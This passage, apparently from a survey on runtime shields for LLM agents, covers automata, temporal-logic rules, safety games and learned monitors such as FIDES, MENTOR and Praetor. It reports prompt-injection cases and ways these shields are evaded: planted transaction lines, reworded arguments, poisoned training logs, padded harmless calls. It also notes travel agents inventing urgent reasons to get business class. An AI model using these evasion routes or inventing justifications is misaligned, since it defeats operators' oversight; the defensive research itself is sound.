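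|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit approval | 0% of runs | 1.2% of chains | Delete a file only after approval |
| Clock times | none | none | Share data only within 24 hours of consent |
| State before and after a call | none | none | Start a machine only if its valve is open |
| Whether an action is reversible | none | none | Ask before anything permanent |

Kekatos and colleagues could test timed rules only on logs they wrote themselves. Those tests show that the logic can express such rules, but not that the rules catch attacks. Approvals do occur when the user takes part in the conversation. In τ-bench, a benchmark of customer-service tasks, 52.5% of 1,980 recorded runs contained explicit permission before the agent changed anything. But τ-bench has no attacks, so a good test of approval rules would need to combine its kind of conversation with AgentDojo's attacks.

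### Where the data came from

A rule about the order of calls can't distinguish two of AgentDojo's banking runs, because both make the same three calls, which read the inbox, look up past transactions and send money. In the harmless run, the money goes to a supplier whose account appears in the transaction history, while in the attacked run it goes to an account that appears only in the text of an email.

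Kekatos and colleagues therefore tried a rule that flags a transfer only if its recipient has not appeared earlier as a party to a transaction. This cut false alarms from 11 to six of 25 harmless banking runs, but detection also fell, from 79.2% to 70.0%. The labeller identified known recipients by the format of the text, so an attacker could plant a line that looked like a transaction record. Planted lines made the attacker's account "known" in 94% of the runs that the rule had flagged. The researchers then treated an account as known only if it appeared in the result of a lookup the agent had made. This blocked every planted line without changing detection, though an attacker who controls the lookup tool could still get past the rule.

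A more general approach is to attach a label to every piece of data and carry it along wherever the data goes. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, do this in a system called FIDES. One part of the label records whether the data is trusted, and another records who may read it. If the agent combines two pieces of data, the result is trusted only if both were, and only people allowed to read both may read it. FIDES then applies two policies before a call:

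- A call with serious consequences may run only if trusted data alone has influenced it.
- A call that sends data out may run only if every recipient is allowed to read that data.

One untrusted email in the planning model's context would taint the whole conversation and block most later calls, so FIDES gives the model a variable name in place of untrusted text. The model can pass that name to another tool. If it needs information from the text, it can query a second model that has no tools. That model's answer can be restricted to yes or no, which makes it hard for a planted instruction to reach the planning model.

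In AgentDojo, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent, and none succeeded against FIDES with its policies on. The researchers had labelled as untrusted every data field that at least one of the benchmark's attacks used, so they knew in advance where the attacks would come from. A shop would have to choose which fields to label without such a list. FIDES also completed fewer tasks when there was no attack. Using GPT-4o, it completed 59.0% of office tasks and 52.5% of banking tasks, against 75.0% and 98.8% for the ordinary agent. Many of the lost banking tasks asked the agent to follow instructions in a file, which the policies forbid.

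The automaton is still needed alongside this kind of data tracking. If a trusted employee asks for order 17 to be refunded twice, the second request is as trustworthy as the first, and FIDES's two policies would allow both. Costa and colleagues note that their system could also keep a history of calls and check rules over it. *CaMeLoT* (2026) similarly adds temporal logic to CaMeL, a design that isolates untrusted content from the part of the agent that plans its calls. To track where the account came from, the refund shield would need only one event for a refund to an account taken from the payment records and another for a refund to an account from anywhere else.

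### When a few facts stand for the whole transcript

A shield may also have to deal with chance, as when a tool sometimes fails or does something unexpected. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, use logs of past runs to bound the probability that an agent causes irreversible harm within $T$ calls. They reduce the transcript $h$ to a state $s$, which consists of a few yes-or-no facts chosen by an engineer. Let $s'$ be a possible state after the next action $a$. Their central assumption is that

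$$\Pr(s' \mid h, a) = \Pr(s' \mid s, a)$$

In words, once the facts and the next action are known, the rest of the transcript doesn't help predict what the action will lead to. The agent may still use the whole transcript to choose the action. This is why the bound can hold for any model behind the shield, including one that wasn't in the logs.

Suppose the refund shield tracks only two facts, "verified" and "refunded", and some customers have already recovered their money through their bank. Refunding these customers pays them twice, but their orders have the same two facts as any other verified order that hasn't been refunded. A log of mostly ordinary orders would make the refund look safer than it is for these customers.

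Baheri and Wei calculate how much such omissions can raise the bound on the risk. Let $\eta$ be the largest difference that the omitted history can make to the probabilities of the next state, adding up the differences over all possible next states. The bound then rises by at most $\tfrac{1}{2}T\eta$. With $T = 10$, an $\eta$ of 0.01 can add 0.05, which equals the entire risk allowance in their file-system experiment. The engineer has to estimate $\eta$ and can use the logs to detect an estimate that is too low, but not to confirm that it is high enough.

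In that experiment, the state recorded four facts: whether the agent was in a protected directory, could write files, had received confirmation and had issued a destructive command. A statistical test found no sign that earlier history mattered. When the researchers deleted the fact about confirmation, the test detected a problem in four of the seven cases with enough data. The test can expose a bad list of facts, but passing it doesn't prove that a list is complete.

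With all four facts, the shield prevented every unsafe outcome in 1,050 episodes with seven agents. Without the shield, one 7-billion-parameter model obeyed a planted instruction to delete and send out logs in 31 of 39 attacked episodes. The shield blocked the deletions, and the model completed 55.3% of its tasks with or without it. This is a much better trade-off than Ray's stricter gate offered. But the researchers had built the file system, and code could read all four facts from it exactly, so no judge had to interpret text.

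### The price of finer labels

Each fact the labeller can report may double the number of different events, since it can be true or false alongside each combination of the others. In the file-system experiment, four facts gave 16 states, and six possible actions made 96 state-action pairs to learn about. A fifth fact would make 192 pairs, with half as much data for each on average. Baheri and Wei ran into this limit when they made their statistical test more detailed. On a grid with known probabilities, they had enough data to test 160 pairs when they considered only the previous state, but none when they also considered the previous action.

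A refund automaton doesn't have to learn probabilities, but finer labels still make it larger. Some add columns to its transition table but require no new states. For example, to forbid refunds above $500, the labeller can use separate events for refunds up to $500 and refunds above it, and the automaton can block the second event in every state.

A rule that refunds above $100 need a manager's approval adds states, because the approval may come several calls before the refund. The automaton needs four states before the refund, one for each combination of verified or not and approved or not, plus the state "refunded". Its events are verify, approve, small refund and large refund. With five states and four events, the table grows from six entries to 20.

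That label has the same flaw as Alice's first approval, since a manager who approves a refund of $120 has also approved one of $450. The shop can fix this by having the manager approve an exact amount, but then each of the 40,000 possible amounts from $100.01 to $500.00 needs its own state, as each payer's account did.

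## Avoiding dead ends and unfinished tasks

Suppose the shop allows only one refund attempt per order, because a payment that looks declined sometimes goes through later. The assistant also may not close a case until the customer has the money. The assistant sends a refund to the customer's card, and the bank declines it. The shield now has to block both a second attempt and closing the case. The shield has enforced both rules correctly, but the assistant is stuck and the customer has no refund.

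To prevent dead ends and unfinished tasks, a shield has to work out where a tool call might lead before allowing it. Researchers in hardware design and reinforcement learning have already solved this problem by treating it as a game.

### A game between the agent and its tools

The agent chooses its calls but not their results. A game on a finite graph keeps the two apart by having the agent move in some positions and the tools in others. Suppose the assistant has already verified the order, and the shop can also refund customers with a gift card, which always works:

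| Position | Who moves next | Possible moves |
|---|---|---|
| ready | assistant | refund to card, go to card pending; issue gift card, go to gift card pending |
| card pending | tool | payment succeeds, go to paid; payment fails, go to declined |
| gift card pending | tool | gift card issued, go to paid |
| declined | assistant | no permitted move |
| paid | assistant | close the case, go to closed |
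| closed | nobody | the task is complete |

The bank doesn't want the refund to fail, but the game treats it as an opponent because the shield must be prepared for every possible result. To find the safe calls, work backwards from the dead end:

1. Remove "declined", because the assistant has no permitted move there.
2. Remove "card pending", because the payment may fail and the assistant can't prevent that.
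3. Keep "ready", because the gift card still leads to a remaining position, but forbid the card refund there.
4. Stop, because no other remaining position can lead to a removed one.

In general, let $L_0$ contain every violation and dead end. The procedure then repeats

$$L_{i+1} = L_i \cup \{v \in V_{\text{agent}} : \text{every move from } v \text{ leads into } L_i\} \cup \{v \in V_{\text{tool}} : \text{some move from } v \text{ leads into } L_i\}$$

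until the set stops growing. An agent position is lost only if all its moves are bad, while one bad result is enough to lose a tool position. The positions left over are the winning region, and the shield allows a call only if every possible result stays inside it.

This shield never leaves the assistant in a dead end, but it forbids every card refund, including the many that would have succeeded. It therefore isn't transparent, because it interferes with permitted runs. The shop would do better to change its rules so that the assistant can hand a declined refund to a colleague. "Declined" would then no longer be a dead end, and the procedure would remove nothing.

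If the gift-card tool could fail too, the procedure would also remove "ready", and no shield could guarantee that the assistant finishes. In *Explanations for Unrealizability of Infinite-State Safety Shields*, Rodríguez, Shaik and colleagues (2025) look for short explanations of such failures. In their example, the environment picks an integer $x$ at each step and the system answers with an integer $y$. Whenever $x$ is below 2, the next $y$ must be above 1, and whenever $x$ is at least 2, the current $y$ must be below $x$. The environment wins by playing 1 and then 2, because the second $y$ would have to lie strictly between 1 and 2, and no integer does. Such an explanation shows the rule-writer which events make the rules impossible to satisfy.

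The game also ignores probabilities, so a one-in-a-million decline counts as much as a likely one. Baheri and Wei instead bound the probability of harm. Their algorithm starts with all actions allowed and forbids one at a time until the risk is low enough. At each step, it forbids the action whose removal adds the most safety relative to the autonomy lost. They don't claim that the result is the least restrictive shield possible.

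### From traffic lights to language models

The word "shield" comes from *Shield Synthesis* (Bloem, Könighofer and colleagues, 2015), which proposed a way to protect hardware too complex to verify completely. The shield reads a circuit's inputs and outputs and corrects an output only when necessary. One example is a traffic-light controller where two roads cross. However complicated the controller is, the shield needs only three rules: the two roads must never both have green, both must have red when an emergency vehicle approaches, and green may not pass directly from one road to the other.

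A circuit can't wait, so this shield can't halt the system, as Schneider's monitors do, or hold outputs back, as edit automata do. It must also act early enough. In a small example in the paper, a wrong output leads to a state where the next input alone determines whether the system becomes unsafe, so the shield has to correct that output immediately. Solving the game identifies such outputs in advance, in time proportional to the number of positions and moves.

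*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) applied the idea to agents that learn by trial and error. One of its examples is a 100-litre water tank that must neither overflow nor run dry. Once opened, the valve must stay open for at least three seconds, and it lets in up to 2 litres per second. If the tank holds more than 93 litres, opening the valve may cause an overflow before the valve can be closed again, so the shield forbids opening it.

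They proved that their shield always leaves the agent at least one action, and that it forbids an action only if some environment consistent with its model could then cause a violation, whatever the agent did next. Both results require the model to include everything the environment might do, though it can be coarse. If the shop's model assumes that the gift card tool always works, the assistant can still get stuck when the tool fails.

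A safety game also does not ensure that a task gets finished. A real assistant could verify the same order forever without leaving the winning region. The refund graph does not show this problem because it leaves out harmless repeated calls. Anand, Nayak and colleagues (2025) address it in *Follow the STARs* by adding progress requirements to shielding. They compute a "strategy template", which lists actions the agent must never take, actions it must eventually stop taking, and groups of actions from which it must keep choosing as long as the opportunity recurs. If a robot keeps passing up a required action, a counter steadily raises the probability of that action. A setting controls how strongly the shield intervenes, so the robot can otherwise follow its learned behaviour.

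### Three kinds of formula

Nobody wants to draw a game graph for a long rule book by hand. Linear temporal logic (LTL) is a compact notation for rules about the order of events, and software can convert its formulas into automata and games. It has the following operators:

- $\mathbf{G}\,\varphi$ means the same as $\Box\,\varphi$: $\varphi$ holds at every event from now on.
- $\mathbf{F}\,\varphi$ means that $\varphi$ holds now or at some later event.
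- $\mathbf{X}\,\varphi$ means that there is a next event and $\varphi$ holds there.
- $\varphi\ \mathbf{W}\ \psi$ means that $\varphi$ holds until $\psi$ does, or throughout if $\psi$ never does.

Three patterns cover the refund assistant's rules:

| Pattern | Formula | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| before | $\neg\mathit{refund}\ \mathbf{W}\ \mathit{verify}$ | no refund until a verification has happened |
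| never after | $\mathbf{G}(\mathit{refund} \rightarrow \neg\mathbf{X}\,\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{refund})$ | no refund after an earlier refund |
| eventually | $\mathbf{F}\,\mathit{paid}$ | the customer has the money before the run ends |

A shield can't enforce the "eventually" formula as it stands, just as it can't enforce the rule about confirmation emails. But if the agent has to call `done` to end its run, the shield can block that call until the customer has been paid. This new rule, "never finish before the customer is paid", is a safety property. It prevents the agent from declaring an unfinished task complete, but the agent can still waste its remaining calls.

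### How MENTOR turns a manual into a shield

Anand and colleagues combined these ideas in MENTOR, a shield for language-model agents that follow written manuals. Their main example is a travel manual that requires the agent to check the distance before any booking, forbids flights of less than 500 km, and allows business class only if the trip is urgent and no economy seat is available. A user asks for a business-class trip from Toronto to Chicago and mentions no urgent reason.

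The first step in building the shield uses three language-model agents. A translator turns the manual into formulas. An evaluator reads the same manual, writes sample runs and labels each as compliant or not. An ordinary program checks whether the formulas agree with those labels. If they don't, the translator revises the formulas or contests a label. An orchestrator resolves any remaining disagreements. The process stops when the formulas and labels agree or after a fixed number of rounds.

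The software then converts the formulas into a game in which each position records the requirements that the rest of the run must satisfy. At the start, for example, the agent must check the distance and make a booking. Once it has checked the distance, it only has to make the booking, but it must not book a flight if the distance was short. Two histories that leave the same requirements share a position, much as equivalent histories share a state in a minimal automaton.

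The software computes a strategy template from this game, marking calls as unsafe or progressing. An unsafe call breaks a rule immediately or makes a later violation unavoidable, while a progressing call helps complete an outstanding duty. Before the distance check, the two booking tools and `done` are unsafe, and `check_distance` is progressing. If the distance is 700 km, booking a flight becomes progressing, while another distance check is allowed but doesn't help. `done` remains unsafe until a booking succeeds.

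The template covers only the names of tools. For their arguments, MENTOR uses Z3, a solver that searches for values satisfying a set of logical and arithmetic conditions. The rule on business class is

$$a[\mathit{class}] = \mathit{business} \rightarrow \mathit{business\_allowed}(h, x, y)$$

where $a$ holds the call's arguments, $h$ is the history, and $x$ and $y$ are the origin and destination. The history contains no urgent reason, so the condition on the right is false and business class is forbidden. The solver then finds a permitted value, economy, which MENTOR can suggest to the agent.

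The labeller is a language model. Before the first call, it converts the user's request into a structured event with fields for the route, the class and whether the trip is urgent. When a tool returns free text, the labeller assigns one of a few predefined labels, such as "500 km or more", or no label. Every step after labelling is deterministic. MENTOR also keeps a separate record for each route, so checking the distance to Chicago doesn't permit a booking to Montreal.

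MENTOR can deliver its decisions in two ways. The first is by message, as with the premature train booking described earlier. The message includes any suggested call with its arguments filled in, and after a permitted call, the message lists any unfinished duties.

The second way changes how the model writes its next call. A language model produces text in small pieces called tokens and assigns each possible next token a probability $p(\tau)$. Where MENTOR has access to these probabilities, it replaces them with

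$$\tilde p(\tau) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } \tau \text{ can lead only to unsafe calls} \\ p(\tau) + \eta\, b_\tau & \text{if } \tau \text{ continues a progressing call} \\ p(\tau) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and rescales them to add up to 1. This is the rule for tool names. For arguments, MENTOR masks only a token that would complete a forbidden value. The counter $b_\tau$ starts at 1 and grows each time the agent passes up the progressing call, as in the robot shield. The constant $\eta$ was 0.5 in the experiments, so the push is strong from the start. MENTOR still checks the finished call, because two arguments can each be acceptable but form a forbidden combination.

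### How well MENTOR worked

The experiments used four sets of tasks from *MANTRA* (2026), a benchmark that generates compliance checks from manuals and validates them with a solver, and two sets from the AgentOrca benchmark. Anand and colleagues ran each task five times and reported the share of tasks on which all five runs succeeded. This measure is strict, since an agent that succeeds in 90% of independent runs will succeed in all five only 59% of the time.

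For two commercial models on *MANTRA*, the shares without a shield and with MENTOR's messages were:

| Tasks | GPT-5.4 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 62% → 77% | 64% → 72% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 49% → 63% | 58% → 72% |
| Retail | 21% → 40% | 23% → 26% |
| Airline | 34% → 61% | 55% → 64% |

Some gains on AgentOrca were much larger. Llama 3.1, a small open-weight model with 8 billion parameters, rose from 0% to 76% on banking tasks and from 0% to 85% on healthcare tasks. Qwen3.6, a stronger open-weight model, had less room to improve and went from 87% to 92% on healthcare.

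On *MANTRA*, the researchers also compared MENTOR with AgentSpec, Progent and DynaGuard, a language model that judges each call. Averaged over four open-weight agents, the success rates in a single run were:

| Tasks | No shield | DynaGuard | Progent | AgentSpec | MENTOR, messages | MENTOR, tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations | 56% | 36% | 58% | 65% | 76% | 69% |
| Sneaky Sasquatch | 51% | 48% | 48% | 48% | 72% | 70% |
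| Retail | 31% | 26% | 34% | 39% | 48% | 49% |
| Airline | 45% | 36% | 46% | 51% | 65% | 63% |

MENTOR had the best average on every set, but it was not the best for every agent. On operations tasks, Qwen3.6 scored 84% with AgentSpec and 79% with MENTOR's messages. Its gain from MENTOR on retail is unclear because its score without a shield on the all-five measure is 21% in the main results but 39% in an appendix, and 39% is about the same as its score with MENTOR. For GPT-5.4 mini on Sneaky Sasquatch, the share of tasks solved at least once in five runs fell from 95% to 86%, so the shield made the agent more consistent without widening the range of tasks it could solve.

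The comparison has weaknesses. The same four researchers created MENTOR and *MANTRA*, and they used MENTOR's translation process to write the AgentSpec rules. AgentSpec's own rule generator did about as well in a separate test, so this choice probably made little difference. More importantly, no experiment removed the game's lookahead or the advice while keeping the rest of MENTOR, so it is unclear how much either contributes. A shield without lookahead could have made every block in the travel example.

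The results also depend heavily on the language models that support the shield. When Claude Sonnet wrote the formulas instead of Claude Opus 5, the share of operations tasks that Qwen3 completed in all three runs fell from 64% to 34%. The choice of labeller mattered even more on Sneaky Sasquatch, where the same agent scored 80% with GPT-4.1 as the labeller but only 5% with Qwen3, far worse than with no shield. Using a small model trained on GPT-4.1's labels brought the score back up to 68%.

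On operations tasks, the shield added less than two seconds to Llama 3.1's average time per call. Messages increased it from 0.59 to 0.73 seconds, and token masking increased it to 2.26 seconds. Labelling with GPT-4.1 cost between 0.3 and 1.2 cents per task. Anand and colleagues don't report how many positions their games had or how long the games took to build, so the experiments don't show whether the method would work with a much larger set of rules.

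### Whether blocking is enough

Blocking a forbidden call stops it, but the agent may then not know what to do instead. In the business-class example, AgentSpec blocked the forbidden booking in 13 of 20 runs without suggesting an alternative, and in five of those runs the agent never booked a flight, even though an economy ticket was available and permitted the whole time.

In a more extreme case, DynaGuard blocked 50 calls in a row while an agent cycled through the same three lookups. DynaGuard did explain its decision, but the explanation was wrong, because the manual required the user's confirmation only for certain actions. The case is limited evidence for guidance, since better advice can't help an agent when the shield mistakenly blocks every useful action.

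*LEANGUARD* (2026) tests this more directly by comparing bare refusals with refusals that explain what is missing. Across five models, explanations reduced blocked calls from 983 to 719. Agents met the missing requirement and successfully repeated the call after 9.1% of denied actions, up from 5.5%. Overall task success rose only from 68.9% to 70.9%, a difference that could be due to chance. Explanations therefore seem to reduce pointless repetition, but they don't turn most refusals into completed tasks.

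Some agents ignore even exact instructions. In one *MANTRA* task, Llama 3.1 had to check a clinic's food inventory before feeding a patient with low magnesium. When the agent tried to feed the patient first, MENTOR blocked the call and named the inventory check as the next step. The agent tried other calls and then repeated the blocked one, so the patient got no food. With token masking, the agent could not write the forbidden call, so it checked the inventory, found cheese and treated the patient.

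Over the whole Sneaky Sasquatch set, Llama 3.1 completed 9% of tasks in all five runs with messages and 42% with masking. But masking did worse for Qwen3.6 on retail tasks, where the figure was 39% with messages and 18% with masking. Agents also tended to make more calls with masking. On airline tasks, Qwen3 proposed an average of 14.2 calls per task with masking and 4.2 with messages.

Agent-C, the system presented in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), also intervenes while the model is writing. It checks whether the history plus the proposed call obeys the rules and, if not, has the model generate a different call. On customer-service tasks, it raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of following the rules from 77.4% to 100%, and its rate of completing tasks within them from 71.8% to 75.2%. Agent-C does not solve a game against the tools. It can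 plausibly manage without doing so for rules such as "authenticate the customer first", since an agent that has forgotten a prerequisite can usually still go back and do it. Lookahead becomes important when a permitted call can have an irreversible result, like the declined card refund.

An agent may also need advice before it proposes anything a shield could block. *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) studies telephone support, where an agent must diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and check the result. Much of this happens in conversation, without a risky tool call. The system turns the policy into a graph, and a language model tracks the agent's place in it and recommends the next step before each reply. The share of telecom tasks completed in all four runs rose from 19% to 61%, compared with 20% for a guard that gave advice only when the agent proposed a change to the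 customer's account.

The graph itself contributed much of this gain. On a subset of 40 telecom tasks, the full system scored 67.5%, compared with 35% when the tracking model had the policy as plain text instead of a graph. Scores on retail tasks, which have few rules about the order of steps, barely improved, from 59.6% to 61.4%. PolicyGuide also doesn't guarantee safety. After it intercepts one unauthorised change, it lets further attempts through until the customer's next message, so an agent that ignores the advice and tries again before then will succeed.

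MENTOR checks every call, but it can't guarantee completion either. In the *MANTRA* experiments, it stopped blocking `done` after 25 calls, even if duties were still open, and each run ended after at most 40 calls.

### When the formulas misread the manual

Solving the game correctly ensures that the shield enforces the formulas, but not that the formulas match the manual. MENTOR's sample runs catch some errors. However, the evaluator that labels those runs is also a language model given the same text, so it can make the same mistakes as the translator. Anand and colleagues accept that agreement between the two is only evidence of a correct translation.

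The benchmarks can contain such mistakes too. On a third benchmark, SOP-Bench, agents had to look up a patient's insurance and other details and pass the results to a registration tool. The scoring program never checked what they passed. Of the unshielded Qwen3 runs that the program counted as successes, 68% registered the patient with details that didn't match the lookups. None of the successful runs with MENTOR's messages did, because one of MENTOR's rules required the details to match. Anand and colleagues left SOP-Bench out of their main results.

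For the refund assistant, the sentence "refund each order only once" could mean one successful payment or one attempt. If the translator and the evaluator both choose "one attempt", every sample run will agree with the formulas. The shield will then forbid a second try after a declined card, even if the shop only meant to avoid paying twice.

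## Where the automaton comes from

MENTOR builds its shield from a written manual, and a developer can also draw the phases of a workflow by hand. Many agents have no manual, or one with gaps. Software can then learn an automaton from logs of past runs, or a planning model can write one for each request. A platform that rewinds or copies a running agent may also have to compute a new automaton in the middle of a task. Each source relies on different assumptions and tends to produce different mistakes:

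| Source | What it assumes | Typical mistake |
|---|---|---|
| A manual | the formulas mean what the manual's author meant | enforcing a misreading |
| Logs of past runs | the runs were acceptable and resemble future work | blocking rare but legitimate steps, or allowing bad habits |
| The user's request | a planner can foresee the steps, and the request itself is within the rules | leaving out a step that the task turns out to need |
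| A policy and the record of the current run | the record is complete and shows which calls concern the same action | treating a repeated request as a new one |

### Usual and permitted

A log shows what an agent usually does, which may differ from what it is permitted to do. Let $U$ be the set of finite traces that a learned automaton accepts, and let $P$ be the set that the shop's rules permit. For the two refund rules, the shield is sound if $U \subseteq P$ and transparent if $P \subseteq U$. Learning from logs guarantees neither property. If a permitted refund is so rare that no log contains it, the shield will block it. And if the assistant has often refunded orders without verifying them, the shield will allow that too.

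Someone therefore has to decide which runs are fit to learn from. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) learns a limit on an agent's calls from earlier runs, and tracks whether each argument came from the user, a trusted source or an untrusted one. It counts a run as benign if none of the data the agent could read contained an injected instruction. This definition excludes attacks but not the agent's own mistakes. The travel agents that invented urgent reasons for business class did so without an attacker, so their runs could count as benign.

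Even perfectly clean logs would not determine the policy, because many automata fit the same runs. One accepts exactly those runs, and another accepts every possible run. Gold proved in 1967 that no method can learn, from permitted examples alone, every set of traces that a finite automaton can recognise.

Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026), in *Automata from Agent Traces*, found both extremes when learning automata from 2,000 runs of a coding agent. One standard learning algorithm merged everything into a single state that accepts any run. Another, stopped after two minutes, produced an automaton with 59,510 states that still fitted new runs poorly. A useful learner has to merge some histories but not others, and which ones it merges determines which rules the shield can enforce.

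### Remembering only the last step

Cho and colleagues use a very simple rule, which merges all histories that end in the same activity. An activity is a label for one step, such as the name of the tool. The automaton has a start state and one state for each activity, so if $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of activities,

$$|Q| = |\mathcal{A}| + 1$$

The automaton starts with a transition wherever one activity directly followed another in the logs. The method then drops any transition that occurred only once, unless it is a state's only exit.

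This gave automata with 7 to 43 states on twelve public datasets of web, coding, desktop and customer-service agent runs. They scored at least 0.997 for fit on runs held back from training, where 1 is perfect.

Suppose the refund assistant's logs contain many runs of two permitted kinds, "verify, verify, refund" and "verify, refund, verify". The learned automaton has these transitions:

| Last activity | verify | refund |
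|---|---|---|
| none | run | block |
| verify | run | run |
| refund | run | block |

Like the correct automaton, this one has three states. It blocks a refund that comes first and a refund that directly follows another. But it accepts the double refund "verify, refund, verify, refund", because the second verification puts it in the same state as the first. This happens even though every transition came from a permitted run. The hand-drawn automaton closes this loophole by staying in "refunded" when the assistant verifies again.

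The automata are small mostly because of how they are built. The largest has 43 states because its dataset, the telecom tasks of τ²-bench, has 42 activities. For the coding agent, the researchers first sorted 175 raw commands into seven categories. If the labels included order numbers, every order would add states.

The automata in *Automata from Agent Traces* are small, but the November 2026 version of the paper states that they are not the minimal DFAs, in the Myhill–Nerode sense, for the observed prefixes. That version drops the phrase "provably minimal", which appears in the abstract in the ICML 2026 listing.

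The close fit shows that the order of an agent's steps is quite regular. Most of the held-out runs followed an overall order that never occurred in training, but the automata could replay them because their pairs of adjacent steps had. On the eight datasets tested, the automata rejected every random run and at least 99.9% of shuffled ones, so they don't accept just any sequence. The regularity also carries over between models. On the customer-service datasets, an automaton learned from one model's runs fitted the other models' runs with average scores of 0.962 to 0.990.

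A good fit is much weaker evidence of safety. The logs include failed runs, which make up 84.3% of the coding agent's data, so a new run can fit well by resembling a failure. The fit score alone separated failed runs from successful ones no better than guessing, with an AUC of about 0.50. On τ²-bench, successful and failed runs produced automata with the same structure. Failing a task is also different from breaking a rule, since an assistant can fail harmlessly or succeed by skipping a check.

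The researchers also altered real runs to test whether the automata would reject them. The automata rejected at least 93% of runs with two adjacent steps swapped on every dataset. They rejected fewer runs with one step deleted, at 80% for retail, 77% for airline and 61% for telecom tasks. This is a serious weakness in a shield, because an agent that skips a verification has deleted a step.

Failure prediction improved when Cho and colleagues added information such as how often a run visited each state, how long its messages were and how many errors occurred there. The AUC reached 0.941 on telecom tasks and 0.894 on ATBench, a benchmark that labels whole runs as safe or unsafe. These scores could help a reviewer decide which runs to inspect, but they don't define which calls are permitted.

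Using such information to make decisions is also harder than using it to rank runs. A simple monitor for the coding agent scored 0.904 on F1, which combines precision and recall. Flagging every run would have scored 0.914, because most of the runs failed.

### How Praetor learns a longer history

*Enforcing Benign Trajectories* (Dang, 2026) presents Praetor, a shield that tracks more past calls and also checks arguments. Each state consists of the current tool and the three before it. After "verify, refund, email, close", for example, the state is close preceded by verify, refund and email. The next call removes that verify call from the state.

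Praetor builds its automaton in four steps:

1. It converts each logged run into a sequence of these states.
2. It adds a transition for each observed step from one state to the next, and stores the arguments of the call.
3. It prunes states with too little data.
4. It computes bounds on the arguments for each remaining transition.

The bounds depend on the type of argument. For a number, Praetor takes the smallest and largest logged values and widens the range slightly:

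$$[\,x_{\min} - \varepsilon\,|x_{\min}|,\;\; x_{\max} + \varepsilon\,|x_{\max}|\,]$$

If the logged refunds ranged from \$5 to \$200 and $\varepsilon$ were 0.1, the shield would accept \$4.50 to \$220. For free text, a small language model converts each string into a list of 384 numbers, so that similar texts lie close together. A new string passes if its list is close enough to the average of the logged ones. Arguments with a fixed set of options and sensitive arguments such as file paths must match a logged value exactly.

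At run time, Praetor works like the refund shield, except that it also blocks a call if an argument is out of bounds.

The bounds describe usual values, too. If the shop allows refunds up to \$500, the shield in the example will wrongly block one for \$300. If the limit is \$100 and the logs contain a mistaken refund of \$200, the shield will allow the same mistake again. If order numbers rise over time, a range learned from last year's orders will eventually exclude new ones.

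Remembering the last four calls catches some double refunds that remembering only the last call misses, but not all of them. Some customers ask about several orders, so the logs may contain runs that verify four times before a refund and others that verify four times after one. Both kinds of run reach the same state, in which the last four calls are all verifies. An assistant could therefore refund order 17, verify four times and refund order 17 again. With a longer window, the same double refund is still possible after more verifications. The rule "refund each order only once" needs a record that never expires, which a fixed-length window can't provide.

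### What the tests of Praetor found

Dang tested Praetor on scenarios from Agent Security Bench (ASB), with 1,000 attempts for each of five kinds of attack. Three scenarios had structured workflows: customer service, operating-system automation and database administration. The other two, travel planning and research, were more open-ended. For three of the five agents, the paper gives both the size of the automaton and the share of attacks that succeeded:

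| Agent | Tools | States | Transitions | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer service | 15 | 450 | 620 | 1.5% |
| Travel planner | 32 | 840 | 1,210 | 8.6% |
| Research agent | 64 | 1,120 | 1,650 | 12.6% |

Praetor reduced the average attack success rate across the three structured workflows from 79.0% to 2.2%. Aegis, a scanner that checks calls for suspicious patterns and unusual frequencies, reduced it to 12.8%, and the two together reduced it to 0.8%. Praetor did worse on open-ended tasks because legitimate runs vary more there, so the learned automaton has to allow more behavior.

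A simple list of known tools would provide some of this protection. Of the customer-service attacks that tried to steal data in several steps, 42% failed because the final tool wasn't in the automaton. The other 58% used a known tool at an unusual point, which only a shield with memory could detect. For operating-system automation, which had 45 tools, 85% of the attacks were of this second kind.

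The shield also caused two of 100 legitimate tasks to fail. With so few tasks, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 7.0%. When Dang increased the number of logged runs from 500 to 5,000, the failure rate fell to 0.2%, while attack success in the structured workflows stayed low at 2.6%. More logged runs therefore seem to help the shield allow rare but legitimate sequences.

However, the legitimate runs came from a different benchmark, ToolBench. A shield trained on ToolBench may block an ASB attack partly because the two benchmarks use tools and arguments differently. A fairer test would also measure how many of ASB's legitimate tasks the shield allows, since those tasks would differ from ToolBench in the same ways.

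The choice of three earlier tools was a compromise. Dang built a set of attacks that make three harmless calls before the harmful one. All of them succeeded when the state included only one earlier tool, 45% succeeded with two, and none succeeded with three. Blocking attacks that begin with more harmless calls might require including more earlier tools in the state.

Lengthening the window to four and then five tools barely changed overall attack success, which fell from 2.2% to 2.1% and then 2.0%. But the share of legitimate tasks that failed rose from 2.0% to 3.2% and then 7.1%. A longer window splits the same runs among more states, so each state has less data and more states fall below the pruning threshold.

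With more states, Praetor needs more data but runs at almost the same speed. Its throughput stayed within 1.5% of 12,500 calls per second for test automata with 10 to 10,000 states, because the shield looks up only one transition per call. The median delay was 2.2 milliseconds, mostly from the language model that checks text arguments.

That text check is the weakest part of the shield. In a test with 500 reworded harmful arguments, 18% passed. Exact matching for sensitive arguments cut this to 0.4%, but only if the operator had listed every sensitive argument.

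Agents also change after the logs end. When Dang replaced a fifth of the tools, 24.0% of legitimate tasks failed. Adding 350 new sequences, each approved by a person, cut that to 3.8%. The work took an estimated 8.75 hours, or 90 seconds per sequence. The reviewer can finally judge whether an unusual call is permitted, provided they check it against the rules instead of approving whatever looks familiar.

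The original logs need similar care. An attacker who can influence the agent while it produces them could gradually make harmful sequences look normal. Dang therefore recommends recording the training runs in an isolated test environment.

### Problems with the published construction

Praetor's pruning rule, as printed, would delete far more than just the rare states. It removes any state except the start state if the logs contain fewer than three departures from it. It then deletes all transitions into that state and repeats the check until nothing changes.

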